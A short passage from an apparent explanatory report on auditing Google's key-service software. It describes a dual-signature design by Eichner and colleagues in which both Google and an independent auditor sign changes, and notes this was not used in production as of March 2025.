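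A one-time audit also gives little assurance about later versions. Eichner and colleagues' design would let phones require both Google's signature and an independent auditor's on every key-service program or access policy. Google could then not approve a change alone, but its production system did not use this option as of March 2025.
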